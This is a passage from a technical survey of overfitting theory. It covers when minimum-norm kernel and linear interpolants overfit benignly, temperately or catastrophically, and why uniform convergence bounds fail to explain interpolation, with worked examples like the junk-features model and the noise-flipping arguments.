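The benign case requires eigenvalues that decay within a narrow range of rates. Their sum must be finite, so they can't decay as slowly as 1/i, but any power law i^(−a) with a > 1 decays too fast. Even for the sequence in the table, E − 1 shrinks only about as fast as 1/ln n, so halving it requires roughly squaring the sample size. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no common kernel with such slow decay in a fixed dimension.

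Their theorem left gaps between these examples, which *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) closed with a single criterion. Let

r_k = (μ_{k+1} + μ_{k+2} + …) / μ_{k+1},

which counts how many directions of strength μ_{k+1} would match all the directions after the kth. Under the spectral formula, overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to 0, tempered if it tends to a positive constant and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For the power law, k/r_k tends to a − 1, the same as the excess risk divided by σ².

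For the Laplace kernel with inputs on a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues decay like i^(−(d+1)/d). The formula therefore gives E = 1 + 1/d, and the test error tends to

(1 + 1/d)σ².

In d dimensions, an excess risk of σ²/d would be 50% of the noise variance σ² when d is 2, 10% when d is 10 and 2% when d is 50. Mallinar and colleagues tested this by fitting pure noise on spheres of different dimensions. The excess risk fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, but they couldn't tell whether its limit was exactly σ²/d or only a fraction of it.

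In one dimension, we can calculate the limiting excess risk directly, because the Laplace interpolant approaches straight-line interpolation between neighbouring points as the training inputs become dense. At a fraction t of the way from one point to the next, the noise in the prediction is (1 − t)ε₁ + tε₂, which has variance ((1 − t)² + t²)σ². Averaging over t gives an excess risk of 2σ²/3. The formula gives σ², so it correctly predicts tempered overfitting but overestimates the excess risk by 50%.

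The Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically. Mallinar and colleagues assume its eigenvalues decay like exp(−i^(2/d)), so the local slope is (2/d)·i^(2/d) and E eventually grows like n^(2/d). A hundred times as much data multiplies n^(2/d) by 100 when d = 2, by 2.5 when d = 10 and by only 1.2 when d = 50, so in high dimensions the divergence can be too slow to see at practical sample sizes. When they fitted pure noise on a sphere in about a thousand dimensions, the test error hadn't begun to diverge at a million examples.

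A very small ridge penalty prevents the divergence. Adding a fixed constant δ to the diagonal of K, which corresponds to λ = δ/n, changes the equation for κ to Σᵢ wᵢ + δ/κ = n, so κ is at least δ/n. Because the eigenvalues have a finite sum, the number above δ/n is a vanishing fraction of n. Then Σᵢ wᵢ² is negligible compared with n, E tends to 1, and the test error tends to σ² for both kernels.

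### How reliable is the formula?

The derivation treats the values ψ₁(x), ψ₂(x), … at a random input as independent Gaussian variables. For an actual kernel, they are uncorrelated but not independent. On a circle, for example, two of the basis functions are multiples of the sine and cosine of the same angle, so each determines the other up to sign. Mallinar and colleagues call the derivation non-rigorous and recommend checking the assumption for each kernel, although the formula agreed closely with their experiments.

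Proofs now cover several cases. Hastie and colleagues derived the same equations for linear regression with independent random features. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) proved formulas of this type for kernel ridge regression at finite n, under conditions on the eigenfunctions (cited in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, 2025).

In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) replaced the Gaussian variables with independent sub-Gaussian ones, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's up to constants. They proved that the excess risk stays between two positive constants when the eigenvalues follow a power law, and grows at least in proportion to n when the eigenvalues decay exponentially. The proof has to bound the smallest eigenvalue of K from below, because dividing by a tiny eigenvalue amplifies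 the noise.

Cheng and colleagues also found that without independence, eigenvalues that decay as a power law no longer guarantee tempered overfitting. An experiment in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) used inputs drawn uniformly from a disk to compare the Laplace kernel with a neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide neural networks. Both kernels have power-law eigenvalues, but the error from fitting noise levelled off for the Laplace kernel and kept growing for the neural tangent kernel. The eigenvalues are therefore a good guide to the kind of overfitting, but they don't determine it alone.

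### Many weak directions can absorb the noise

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) rigorously describes when the minimum-norm interpolant gets close to the Bayes risk. It studies linear regression with possibly infinitely many features, whose covariance matrix Σ has eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …. The features must be independent and sub-Gaussian after rotation and rescaling.

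Their result uses r_k and a second effective rank,

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} μᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} μᵢ².

The ranks r_k and R_k both count the directions left after removing the k strongest. If p equally weak directions remain, both ranks equal p. If a few of the p directions dominate, both ranks are much smaller than p. R_k always lies between r_k and r_k².

Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. If k\* is a sufficiently small fraction of n, the excess risk from noise is, up to constant factors,

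σ² · (k\*/n + n/R_{k\*}).

If k\* is larger, or no such k exists, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². The upper and lower bounds match up to constants, so the two ranks determine whether the excess risk from fitting noise persists as the sample grows.

The expression comes from splitting the kernel matrix K into a part from the k\* strong directions and a part from the weak ones. Each diagonal entry of the weak part is about τ, the total variance of the weak directions. The off-diagonal entries are sums of many small terms with random signs, which largely cancel. When r_{k\*} is large compared with n, all the eigenvalues of the weak part are within a constant factor of τ, so it acts much like τ times the identity matrix.

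The strong directions therefore go through something close to ridge regression with nλ = τ. Estimating k\* coefficients from n noisy labels costs about σ²k\*/n, as in ordinary regression. The weak directions fit whatever the strong ones leave over, mostly noise, with coefficients αᵢ of about εᵢ/τ. At a new input, their contribution has a variance of about

(nσ²/τ²) · Σ_{i>k\*} μᵢ² = σ²n/R_{k\*}.

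At a training input, the weak features match that example exactly and add all of its noise to the prediction. A new input has almost no overlap with any training example in these features, so they add very little noise to its prediction.

As an example, take the junk-features model with 10 informative features of variance 1, 100,000 weak features with a total variance of 10, and n = 1,000. Without the constants, the expression gives

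σ² · (10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = 0.02σ².

The spectral formula gives E = 1.02, which is the same excess. Half of it comes from estimating the informative coefficients and half from the noise stored in the weak features.

The weak directions must be numerous enough to absorb the noise, but their total variance must also be small enough for the interpolant to recover the signal. For features scaled so that μ₁ = 1, this means the total variance r₀ must be small compared with n. In the example, κ is about 0.01, so the informative coefficients shrink by 1%. If the weak features had a total variance of 1,000 instead of 10, κ would be about 1, and the interpolant would recover only half of each informative coefficient.

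These requirements almost conflict when there are infinitely many features and their covariance is fixed. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if μₖ = k^(−a)·(ln(k + 1))^(−b), overfitting is benign only for a = 1 and b > 1. Benign overfitting is possible in many more cases when the number of features is finite but grows faster than n. The leading eigenvalues can then decay exponentially, as long as each feature also has a little independent variance and the total of this added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues therefore regard a very large but finite number of features as the typical setting for benign overfitting.

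*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) later recovered conditions of this kind using uniform convergence. These conditions don't automatically extend to interpolants that minimise other norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when we minimise the sum of the absolute weights, how well the interpolant predicts can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

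### High-dimensional inputs

A standard kernel can produce this kind of implicit ridge penalty when the number of input coordinates, d, is large. Liang and Rakhlin (2018) showed that kernel interpolants can predict well when n and d grow in proportion. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, attribute this result to the kernel's curvature, the high dimension and favourable spectral decay in the data.

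A simple case shows why curvature helps. Take k(x, z) = h(x·z/d) for a smooth function h, and inputs with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. For two different inputs, x·z/d is of order 1/√d, so h is nearly linear there and the kernel value is about h(0) + h′(0)·x·z/d. For an input paired with itself, x·x/d is about 1 and the kernel value is h(1). The diagonal of K therefore exceeds the linear approximation by about

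h(1) − h(0) − h′(0).

For h(t) = eᵗ this is e − 2, or about 0.72. The kernel matrix is close to that of a linear kernel plus 0.72 times the identity, so interpolating with the curved kernel is nearly the same as ridge regression with a linear one.

The nonlinear parts of the kernel absorb noise because the data are too sparse to identify nonlinear functions. For the same reason, the interpolant can't learn a nonlinear signal, so it can predict badly because of bias even when it is insensitive to noise. According to *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025), learning a component of degree m requires about dᵐ examples when all d input directions vary equally. With d = 1,000, a quadratic component requires about a million examples.

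Structure in the data reduces this requirement. Wortsman and Loureiro studied Gaussian inputs whose covariance eigenvalues fall like j^(−α). For α < 1 and a particular family of kernels, they found that the effective dimension r₀, rather than the number of coordinates, governs the excess risk. With 10,000 coordinates and α = ½, r₀ is only about 200. For α > 1, the eigenvalues of polynomial kernels also fall with exponent α. The spectral formula would then predict tempered overfitting even with very many coordinates.

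### Why interpolation fails in fixed dimension

If d stays fixed while n grows, the training inputs fill the space and the high-dimensional argument no longer applies. Rakhlin and Zhai proved that interpolation with the Laplace kernel is then inconsistent when d is odd. Their result assumes a smooth true function that isn't zero everywhere, a density bounded above and below, and random noise of ±1. With probability close to 1, the excess risk is above a positive constant for every bandwidth at once, so choosing the bandwidth from the data doesn't help.

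Their proof splits into two cases by comparing the bandwidth with the typical spacing between neighbouring inputs, which is about n^(−1/d). With a wide bandwidth, the interpolant is smooth at the scale of this spacing, so when it fits a noisy label, it stays far from the true function throughout a small ball around that input. There are about n of these balls, each with a volume of order 1/n, so together they cover a fixed share of the space. With a much narrower bandwidth, the interpolant consists of separate bumps at the training inputs and is close to zero elsewhere, so it misses the true function almost everywhere.

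In *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, Buchholz (2022) extended the result to even dimensions and other kernels. A Sobolev space of order s contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s are square-integrable, and s can be fractional. Interpolation in such a space is inconsistent for any s between d/2 and 3d/4. The Laplace kernel has s = (d + 1)/2, so the theorem covers it for every d above 2.

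The restriction to moderately smooth kernels comes from the proof, which needs an upper bound on the interpolant's norm. This norm depends on the distances between training inputs. When s < d, the typical spacing controls it, but when s > d, the closest pair does, and those two points can be much closer together than is typical. Buchholz conjectures that smoother kernels are inconsistent too. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) proves inconsistency for a class that includes the Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels, but it assumes a fixed arrangement of training inputs rather than random ones.

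Li, Zhang and Lin (2024) instead used the eigenvalues directly. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, summarises their result for Hölder continuous kernels with power-law eigenvalues, under a further condition that limits the size of the eigenfunctions. For any ε > 0, the excess risk is at least of order n^(−ε). This excludes every polynomial rate of convergence but still allows the excess risk to fall like 1/ln n.

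Yang's version of the argument starts from ridge regression. The variance of the ridge solution can only increase as λ decreases, so the interpolant's variance is at least that of a ridge solution with a small positive λ. For μᵢ = i^(−a), the ridge variance is about

(σ²/n) · Σᵢ (μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ))² ∝ σ²λ^(−1/a)/n.

The approximation holds for λ down to slightly above n^(−a), where this expression is only slightly smaller than a constant. Yang removed the continuity assumption and considered norms that measure some of the error's smoothness as well as its size. Under the same condition on the eigenfunctions, the interpolant's error in any such norm grows without limit.

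All these theorems concern the exact minimum-norm interpolant. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved that approximate minimisers fail too. Their result covers every interpolant whose norm is at most γ times the minimum. It also applies to Sobolev norms based on the pth power of the derivatives, for any p ≥ 1, with smoothness s between d/p and 1.5d/p. The excess risk is at least a constant times

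γ^(−pd/(sp − d)).

For p = 2, this is the same range of smoothness as in Buchholz's theorem. With the Laplace kernel in three dimensions, the lower bound falls as γ^(−6), so allowing twice the minimum norm makes it 64 times smaller. The bound still doesn't go to zero as n grows, so an algorithm that finds a slightly different interpolant of similar norm can't be consistent either.

### Adding a narrow spike

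We can avoid these results by changing the kernel. Mallinar and colleagues point out that adding a constant δ to k(x, z) only when x = z adds δ to the diagonal of K. The resulting function equals the ridge regression prediction with λ = δ/n at any new input, but jumps to the observed labels at the training inputs. It therefore interpolates the data and has the same test error as ridge regression, because a new input almost never coincides with a training input.

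This kernel is discontinuous. Haas and colleagues showed in 2023 that a continuous kernel can also be consistent in fixed dimension. Their kernel adds a narrow spike to an ordinary kernel, and the spike gets narrower as n grows. The spikes in the fitted function have to be much narrower than the spacing between inputs, so that the share of the space they cover shrinks to zero. For example, with 10,000 inputs in a unit square, spikes of radius 0.001 cover about 3% of the area.

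The spiked kernel works because it fits the signal and the noise at different length scales, using its smooth part for the signal and its spike for the noise. Rakhlin and Zhai's theorem allows any bandwidth, but the same bandwidth has to fit both. If it is wide, noise in one label affects predictions at other points, and if it is too narrow, the fit loses the signal between training points. Benign overfitting is therefore possible in fixed dimension, but in this example it comes from a ridge penalty built into the kernel, and the predictions are no better than those of ordinary ridge regression.

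### Rare but large errors

Most results on benign overfitting concern the typical or average risk. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, studied how often the risk is much larger than usual in linear regression with n samples and p independent features of equal variance, where p and n grow in proportion but p/n doesn't tend to 1. The probability that the ridgeless risk exceeds its typical value by a fixed amount falls like exp(−c·n ln n) for some constant c. With a fixed ridge penalty, it falls at least as fast as exp(−c′n²).

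A single unusually small eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix causes these failures. The risk contains the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues, so one eigenvalue near zero can dominate it. A ridge penalty keeps the corresponding terms bounded. For fixed n and p, the probability that the excess over the bias is greater than x falls roughly like

x^(−(|p − n| + 1)/2).

An error ten times as large is only ten times as rare when there is one more feature than examples, but 10¹⁰ times as rare when there are 19 more. Very large errors are therefore most likely when the number of features p is close to the number of examples n, where interpolation also performs badly on average. When p is twice n and n is in the hundreds, both probabilities are negligible. Zhu and Lu also proved that every exact linear interpolator has a tail at least this heavy, so choosing a different interpolator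 doesn't remove the problem.

### Were the early results benign or tempered?

The near-optimal accuracy in Belkin and colleagues' 2018 experiments is consistent with tempered overfitting with a small excess risk. Their synthetic inputs had 50 coordinates, and in that dimension the spectral formula gives the Laplace kernel a limiting excess risk of 2% of the noise variance. An experiment of that size can't distinguish such a small excess from zero.

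The excess error from fitting noise is even harder to detect when we measure classification error. Suppose the labels are ±1 and noise flips 10% of them. The average label at an input is then 0.8 or −0.8, with variance 0.36. If fitting the noise adds 2% of this variance to the predictions, their standard deviation is about 0.085. A prediction has the wrong sign only if the noise moves it by more than 0.8, which is over nine standard deviations. A slightly tempered regression method can therefore be almost optimal as a classifier.

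With one-dimensional inputs, the Laplace kernel's interpolant approaches a straight line between neighbouring training points. Between a label of 1 and a label of −1, that line has the sign of the nearer label. In the limit, the classifier therefore becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which has an error of 18% when the Bayes risk is 10%. The same kernel's overfitting can look benign in 50 dimensions, even when it looks clearly tempered in one.

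The Gaussian kernel's results on MNIST are consistent with the prediction that it eventually fails. Mallinar and colleagues fitted both kernels to MNIST with varying amounts of label noise and found the Gaussian kernel more sensitive to the noise, but not catastrophically so. They attribute the lack of catastrophic failure to the high input dimension, and expect the error to diverge only with far more images than the 60,000 in MNIST.

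These limits apply as n grows with d fixed, and a dataset with hundreds of coordinates may be far from that regime. At realistic sample sizes, the weak directions of the kernel can absorb most of the noise, much as they do in the high-dimensional theory. The 2018 results are therefore good evidence that fitting noise can do little harm at those sample sizes. They don't show that the harm disappears as the data grow, and the inconsistency theorems prove that it persists for the Laplace kernel in fixed dimension.

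## Can any uniform convergence bound explain good interpolation?

In some simple linear models, a function that fits the training data exactly predicts well, but no two-sided uniform convergence bound can prove it. This holds even if the class contains only functions that the learning algorithm is likely to output. The proofs don't exclude one-sided bounds, which are enough for a guarantee. Another theorem covers one-sided bounds, but only those that don't depend on the training error or the noise level.

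### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first measured existing bounds. They trained five-layer neural networks on MNIST samples of different sizes n and stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), while two published norm-based bounds grew like n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of 4.8.

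The bounds multiply 1/√n by norms that together grew faster than √n. The product of the layers' spectral norms, which limits how much the network can stretch an input, grew like n. The distance between the initial and final weights grew at least like n^0.4. Belkin and colleagues had already seen label noise make norms grow in kernel machines, but here nobody had added noise.

Measuring distance from a point other than the initial weights does not solve the problem. Two networks that started from the same weights and were trained on independent samples also ended up further apart as n grew, so no centre can keep all the likely networks within a fixed distance.

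These networks were trained with weight updates after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. The measurements also covered only particular bounds, and a better measure of complexity might not have the same problem. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore asked whether any measure could work.

### The smallest class that a bound can use

A norm ball contains many functions that the algorithm would never output, and these can make the gap larger than necessary. We can exclude them for a given algorithm and distribution. Let T be a collection of typical training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, and let F contain only the functions that the algorithm outputs on training sets in T. The two-sided gap is the largest value of |L(f) − L̂(f)| over all f in F and all training sets in T. The tightest possible bound is the smallest such gap over all choices of T.

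A smaller class would leave out some of the algorithm's outputs on typical training sets, so a bound over that class would not cover those outputs. If the gap is large even for the best T, which may be chosen with complete knowledge of the distribution, then no two-sided bound for this algorithm and distribution can be small, whether it uses norms, margins or some other property.

### Flipping the noise

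Nagarajan and Kolter proved that this gap can be close to 1 for a linear classifier that makes almost no errors on new data. Each input in their example has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal coordinates equal 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and the noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 32/D. The algorithm starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step to increase y·f(x) on the training examples, which gives

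f(x) = w·x, with w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The signal coordinates contribute 2n · 2 · ‖u‖² = 4 to the margin y·f(x) of every example. For a training example, w also contains that example's own noise, which adds the noise's squared length, about 32, to the margin. The noise of a new example is nearly orthogonal to w and adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 when n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000.

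| Data | Signal contribution | Noise contribution | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New examples | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training examples with noise flipped | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier fits every training example and misclassifies about 0.004% of new ones. If we reverse the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set and leave the signal and labels unchanged, the classifier gets every example wrong, as the last row shows.

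The noise distribution is symmetric, so the flipped dataset is as likely as the original. A random training set falls outside T with probability at most δ, and the same is true of its flipped version. With δ = 0.05, both are in T with probability at least 90%. When they are, F contains the classifier trained on the original data, and that classifier mislabels every point in the flipped dataset. The gap is |0.00004 − 1|, or almost 1. In general, for any ε > 0 and δ ≤ ¼, a large enough D makes the test error at most ε and the gap at least 1 − ε.

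We can't avoid this by leaving the flipped datasets out of T. Every training set is the flipped version of another, so we would have to exclude one from each pair, which is half of all training sets.

The basic norm-based bound also fails here. The norm of w is about 6√n and the inputs have a squared length of about 32, so the ramp-loss bound with γ = 36 has a complexity term of about 1.9 for every n. This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee for exact fits to noiseless labels, which requires the true function's norm to stay bounded as n grows. Here the signal weakens as n grows, so a function that uses only the signal needs a norm of √n/2 to give every example a margin of 1.

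Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs came from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the label indicated the sphere. To build the bad dataset, they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network's error on random test data fell roughly like 1/√n, but it misclassified every point in the bad dataset, even with about 60,000 training examples. The decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere.

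### The norm ball in the junk-features model

Zhou and colleagues studied the same question for regression with noisy labels, in a setting where the minimum-norm interpolant is consistent. Their junk-features model has independent Gaussian features. A fixed number are informative, each with variance 1, and p are junk, each with variance τ/p. The labels are y = w\*·x + ε, where w\* is zero on the junk features and ε has variance σ². For each n, they let p go to infinity with the total junk variance τ fixed.

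In this limit, the junk features of different examples are orthogonal, and those of each example have squared length τ. To fit a noise value εᵢ, the interpolant adds εᵢ/τ times the junk features of example i to its weights, which adds εᵢ²/τ to the squared norm. The total over all examples is about

σ²n/τ.

The junk weights have no effect on predictions at new inputs and, as noted earlier, the interpolant is consistent if τ/n goes to zero.

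With n = 10,000, τ = 100 and σ² = 1, the squared norm is about 100, apart from a contribution from w\*, and the test error is close to 1. A ball that contains the interpolant must have a radius of about 10. For any weights w in this ball, the generalisation gap is

L(w) − L̂(w) = (w − w\*)ᵀ(Σ − Σ̂)(w − w\*) + terms that stay bounded,

where Σ is the true covariance matrix of the features and Σ̂ is the sample covariance. The largest error in the sample covariance is of order √(τ/n), or 0.1 here. If w − w\* points in the direction of this error, its squared length of 100 multiplies the error to give a gap of order 10. The general formula is

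(σ²n/τ) · √(τ/n) = σ²√(n/τ),

which grows without limit under the same condition that makes the interpolant consistent. With a million examples and τ = 1,000, it is about 32, while the interpolant's test error is still close to 1.

We can construct a function with such a gap. Starting from w\*, we add 7.1 to one informative weight, which increases the squared error on new inputs by 50. We then add junk weights of total length 7.1, chosen to cancel as much of this change as possible on the training data. They can cancel about 10% of it, so the squared error on the training data increases by only 0.9² × 50 = 40.5. The junk weights don't affect predictions on new inputs, so the gap is about 9.5.

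The test error exceeds the training error in this example, so the one-sided gap is also large. Zhou and colleagues expected the one-sided gap over the ball to diverge but didn't prove it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses functions of this type to prove that it does whenever there is at least one informative feature. One-sided bounds over the norm ball therefore don't explain good interpolation either. But the function in the example has a training error of about 41.5, so no algorithm that tries to fit the data would choose it.

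### Flipping the junk features

Zhou and colleagues excluded such functions by applying Nagarajan and Kolter's approach, which keeps only the interpolator's likely outputs. They proved that the two-sided gap is still at least 3σ² in the limit, for any collection T of typical training sets and any δ < ½.

The proof reverses the sign of the junk features in the training set. The interpolant of the flipped data has the same informative weights as before and the opposite junk weights. On the original data, the original interpolant predicts yᵢ = sᵢ + jᵢ, where sᵢ comes from the informative features and jᵢ from the junk. The interpolant of the flipped data therefore predicts sᵢ − jᵢ, and its error is

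yᵢ − (sᵢ − jᵢ) = 2jᵢ.

The informative weights are close to w\*, so jᵢ is close to the noise εᵢ. The average squared error on the original data is therefore about 4σ².

For example, if the true value is 2 and the noise is 0.5, the label is 2.5. The original interpolant predicts about 2.5, while the other predicts about 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The second prediction misses the label by about 1, twice the noise, so its squared error is about four times the squared noise.

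Both interpolants have a test error of about σ², because the junk weights don't affect predictions at new inputs. The function fitted to the flipped data has an error of about 4σ² on the original data, so the gap there is about 3σ². The original and flipped training sets are equally likely, so T must contain both members of some pairs.

A proof of consistency needs a bound that tends to σ², but no two-sided bound can go below 3σ². This failure is less severe than the one in the classification example, where the bound was nearly vacuous. If ‖w\*‖² = 10 and σ² = 1, predicting zero everywhere has a test error of 11, so a bound of 3 would still show that the interpolant had learned most of the signal.

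The result extends beyond the minimum-norm interpolant to any consistent interpolator that minimises a convex penalty on the informative weights plus a symmetric convex penalty on the junk weights. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights is one example.

### High training error is harmless

In both flipping arguments, the function with the large gap has a high training error and a low test error, so choosing it would do no harm. Bartlett and Long point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) that a guarantee of good predictions only requires that functions with high test error be unlikely to fit the training data well.

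Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply to one-sided bounds, but argue that existing techniques bound the two-sided gap anyway. They prove this for PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average error of a randomly drawn function and usually appear in one-sided form.

Rademacher complexity has the same limitation. The symmetrisation argument also holds with the test and training errors swapped, so 2·E[R̂] is also an upper bound on the expected largest value of L̂(f) − L(f). In the classification example with δ = 0.05, that expected value is at least about 0.9 for the class F. Any Rademacher bound for F must be at least this large, even though every classifier in F makes almost no errors on new data. The flipping arguments therefore limit the standard tools even when we only want a one-sided guarantee.

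Other methods could in principle avoid the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues note that some of these methods can control L(f) − L̂(f) much more tightly than L̂(f) − L(f).

### Consistency always implies a one-sided bound

No version of the flipping argument can rule out all one-sided bounds, because Zhou and colleagues showed that every consistent interpolator has one. Let T contain the training sets on which the interpolator's test error is at most σ² + ε. Consistency means that for any fixed ε > 0, T has probability at least 1 − δ once n is large enough. Every function in F then has a test error of at most σ² + ε, by the choice of T. Training errors can't be negative, so

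L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ σ² + ε for every f in F and every training set.

This is the bound that a proof of consistency needs, but the argument is circular because we can define the class only if we already know that the interpolator is consistent. Zhou and colleagues describe the choice between proving uniform convergence first and deriving it from consistency as "essentially one of viewpoint".

A one-sided bound explains why interpolation works only if we can first define its class through a property other than low test error, and then prove the bound from that property. A small norm alone isn't enough, because the one-sided gap over the norm ball diverges. But Zhou and colleagues obtained a tight bound by considering only the functions in the ball that have zero training error.

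### Flipping the signal

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, ruled out non-circular one-sided bounds in a version of Nagarajan and Kolter's classification problem by requiring a single hypothesis class to work for more than one distribution. Two distributions with opposite signals are enough to rule them out.

In the earlier example, the opposite distribution has signal coordinates −2y·u instead of 2y·u. Reversing the signal in a training set from the original distribution, while keeping the noise and labels the same, gives a typical training set from the opposite distribution. The classifier trained on this reversed set has the same noise weights as the one trained on the original set, but its signal weights point the wrong way for the original distribution.

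On the original training set, the signal now contributes −4 to each margin and the noise still contributes about 32, so the margins are about 28 and the training error is zero. On new examples from the original distribution, the margins are about −4, and the classifier is wrong about 99.996% of the time. A class that contains the likely outputs under both distributions must usually contain this classifier too, so the class's one-sided gap is close to 1. Unlike the noise-flipping argument, this one produces a function with low training error and high test error.

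The theorem covers algorithms that nearly maximise the margin for a given norm, as the one-step classifier does here. It also requires that memorising the noise take a smaller norm than learning the signal. In the example, achieving a margin of 1 takes a squared norm of n/32 through the noise and n/4 through the signal. Glasgow and colleagues observe that a norm penalty would therefore not prevent memorisation here, whereas it does in regression with noisy labels.

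Nagarajan and Kolter allowed the class to depend on the direction of the signal. Glasgow and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because someone designing a bound would normally know only what kind of problem the data come from. They therefore require the class to be chosen using only that knowledge. This excludes the circular class in the previous argument, which we can't construct without knowing the true distribution.

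Classical margin bounds have the same problem. The misleading classifier has the same norm as the good one and 28/36, or 78%, of its margin. A bound on the gap that is proportional to 1/margin must be nearly 1 for the misleading classifier, so it is at least 0.78 for the good one. If the bound is proportional to 1/margin², it is at least 0.60. Glasgow and colleagues proved that bounds of this type can't fall below some constant, even for the classifier with the largest margin. They also proved, without using uniform convergence, that every classifier whose margin is close enough to the largest predicts well when the noise is weak enough.

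Reversing the signal doesn't have the same effect in the junk-features model. The resulting function has informative weights close to −w\*, and its errors on the original training data are about twice the signal. Its training error is 4‖w\*‖² and its test error is 4‖w\*‖² + σ², so the gap is σ², exactly what a proof of consistency allows. The reversal argument depends on a signal so weak that a classifier can fit the training data while getting the signal wrong, so it leaves open whether a natural one-sided bound could explain consistent regression.

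### Simpler surrogate functions

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the two-sided failure for the interpolator itself and apply uniform convergence to a different function. They compare the interpolator f̂ with a surrogate g that fits the training data less closely but belongs to a class with a small gap. We can then write

L(f̂) = L̂(g) + [L(g) − L̂(g)] + [L(f̂) − L(g)].

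Uniform convergence limits the first bracket, and a separate argument has to limit the second.

One way to build a surrogate is to remove the noise from the labels. In the junk-features model, let g be the minimum-norm interpolant of the noiseless labels w\*·xᵢ. Since w\* fits these labels, the norm of g is at most ‖w\*‖, and the gap over a ball of this fixed radius goes to zero. g misses each actual label by exactly εᵢ, so its training error is about σ². Uniform convergence therefore implies that its test error is also close to σ².

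The second bracket is the extra test error from fitting the noise. To show that it is small, we have to calculate how much the memorised noise affects predictions at new inputs, for instance with the effective ranks from the previous section. The surrogate argument is valid, but uniform convergence explains only why the signal carries over to new data, not why fitting the noise does so little harm. Nagarajan and Kolter raise the same objection about their linear classifier. Setting its noise weights to zero gives a classifier with a good bound, but this doesn't fully explain why the original works.

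### Bounds that depend only on the fitted function

Bartlett and Long proved a negative result about upper bounds on excess risk that are computed from the fitted function, the sample size n and the failure probability δ. The result applies whether the bound is proved by uniform convergence or by some other method. It assumes that the bound is valid for all distributions whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian of fixed scale. It also assumes that, for a given function, the bound increases by at most a constant factor when the sample size grows by up to a factor of two.

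Every such formula is very loose for the minimum-norm interpolant on some distributions with Gaussian inputs. The interpolant's excess risk is at most of order 1/√n with probability at least 1 − δ, but the formula's value exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least ½. This happens for most sample sizes, and the share of exceptions is at most of order 1/ln(1/δ).

The proof constructs two distributions that lead to the same fitted functions but very different excess risks. It starts from a setting where overfitting is benign. The inputs are Gaussian, with one strong direction and about n² weak ones, and the labels are linear in the inputs plus noise of variance σ². The distribution Q is built from 2n inputs drawn once from this setting. Each sample from Q is one of these inputs, chosen at random, with a fresh noisy label.

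The training set contains about 1.39n examples drawn from Q. Bartlett and Long draw the exact number from a Poisson distribution so that the counts for different inputs are independent. Each input appears 0.69 times on average. About 50% of the inputs never appear, 35% appear once and 15% appear more than once, so the sample contains about n distinct inputs.

The interpolant predicts poorly under Q. If an input appears once in the training data, the interpolant returns its noisy label. When the same input is drawn again with a fresh label, the expected squared error is 2σ², compared with σ² for the true function. A new example has a 35% chance of having such an input, so the excess risk is at least about 0.35σ² for any large n.

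If an input appears several times with different labels, no function can fit them all. The least-squares fit passes through the average of those labels, so replacing the repeated examples with one that has their average label doesn't change the fitted function. This leaves about n examples with distinct Gaussian inputs.

A second distribution, P, produces such examples directly. Each input is a fresh Gaussian draw, and its label is the average of a random number of noisy labels. A sample from P has the same distribution as a sample from Q after averaging, so the fitted function has the same distribution in both cases. But inputs from P never repeat, so overfitting is benign, as in the original setting, and the excess risk goes to zero.

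A valid formula must usually return at least 0.35σ² for functions fitted to data from Q. Fitting data from P produces the same functions, so the formula must return a similar value for P, although the true excess risk there is close to zero. The condition on how fast the formula can increase is necessary because the sample from Q has about 1.39n examples, while the sample from P has n.

### Training error and noise level

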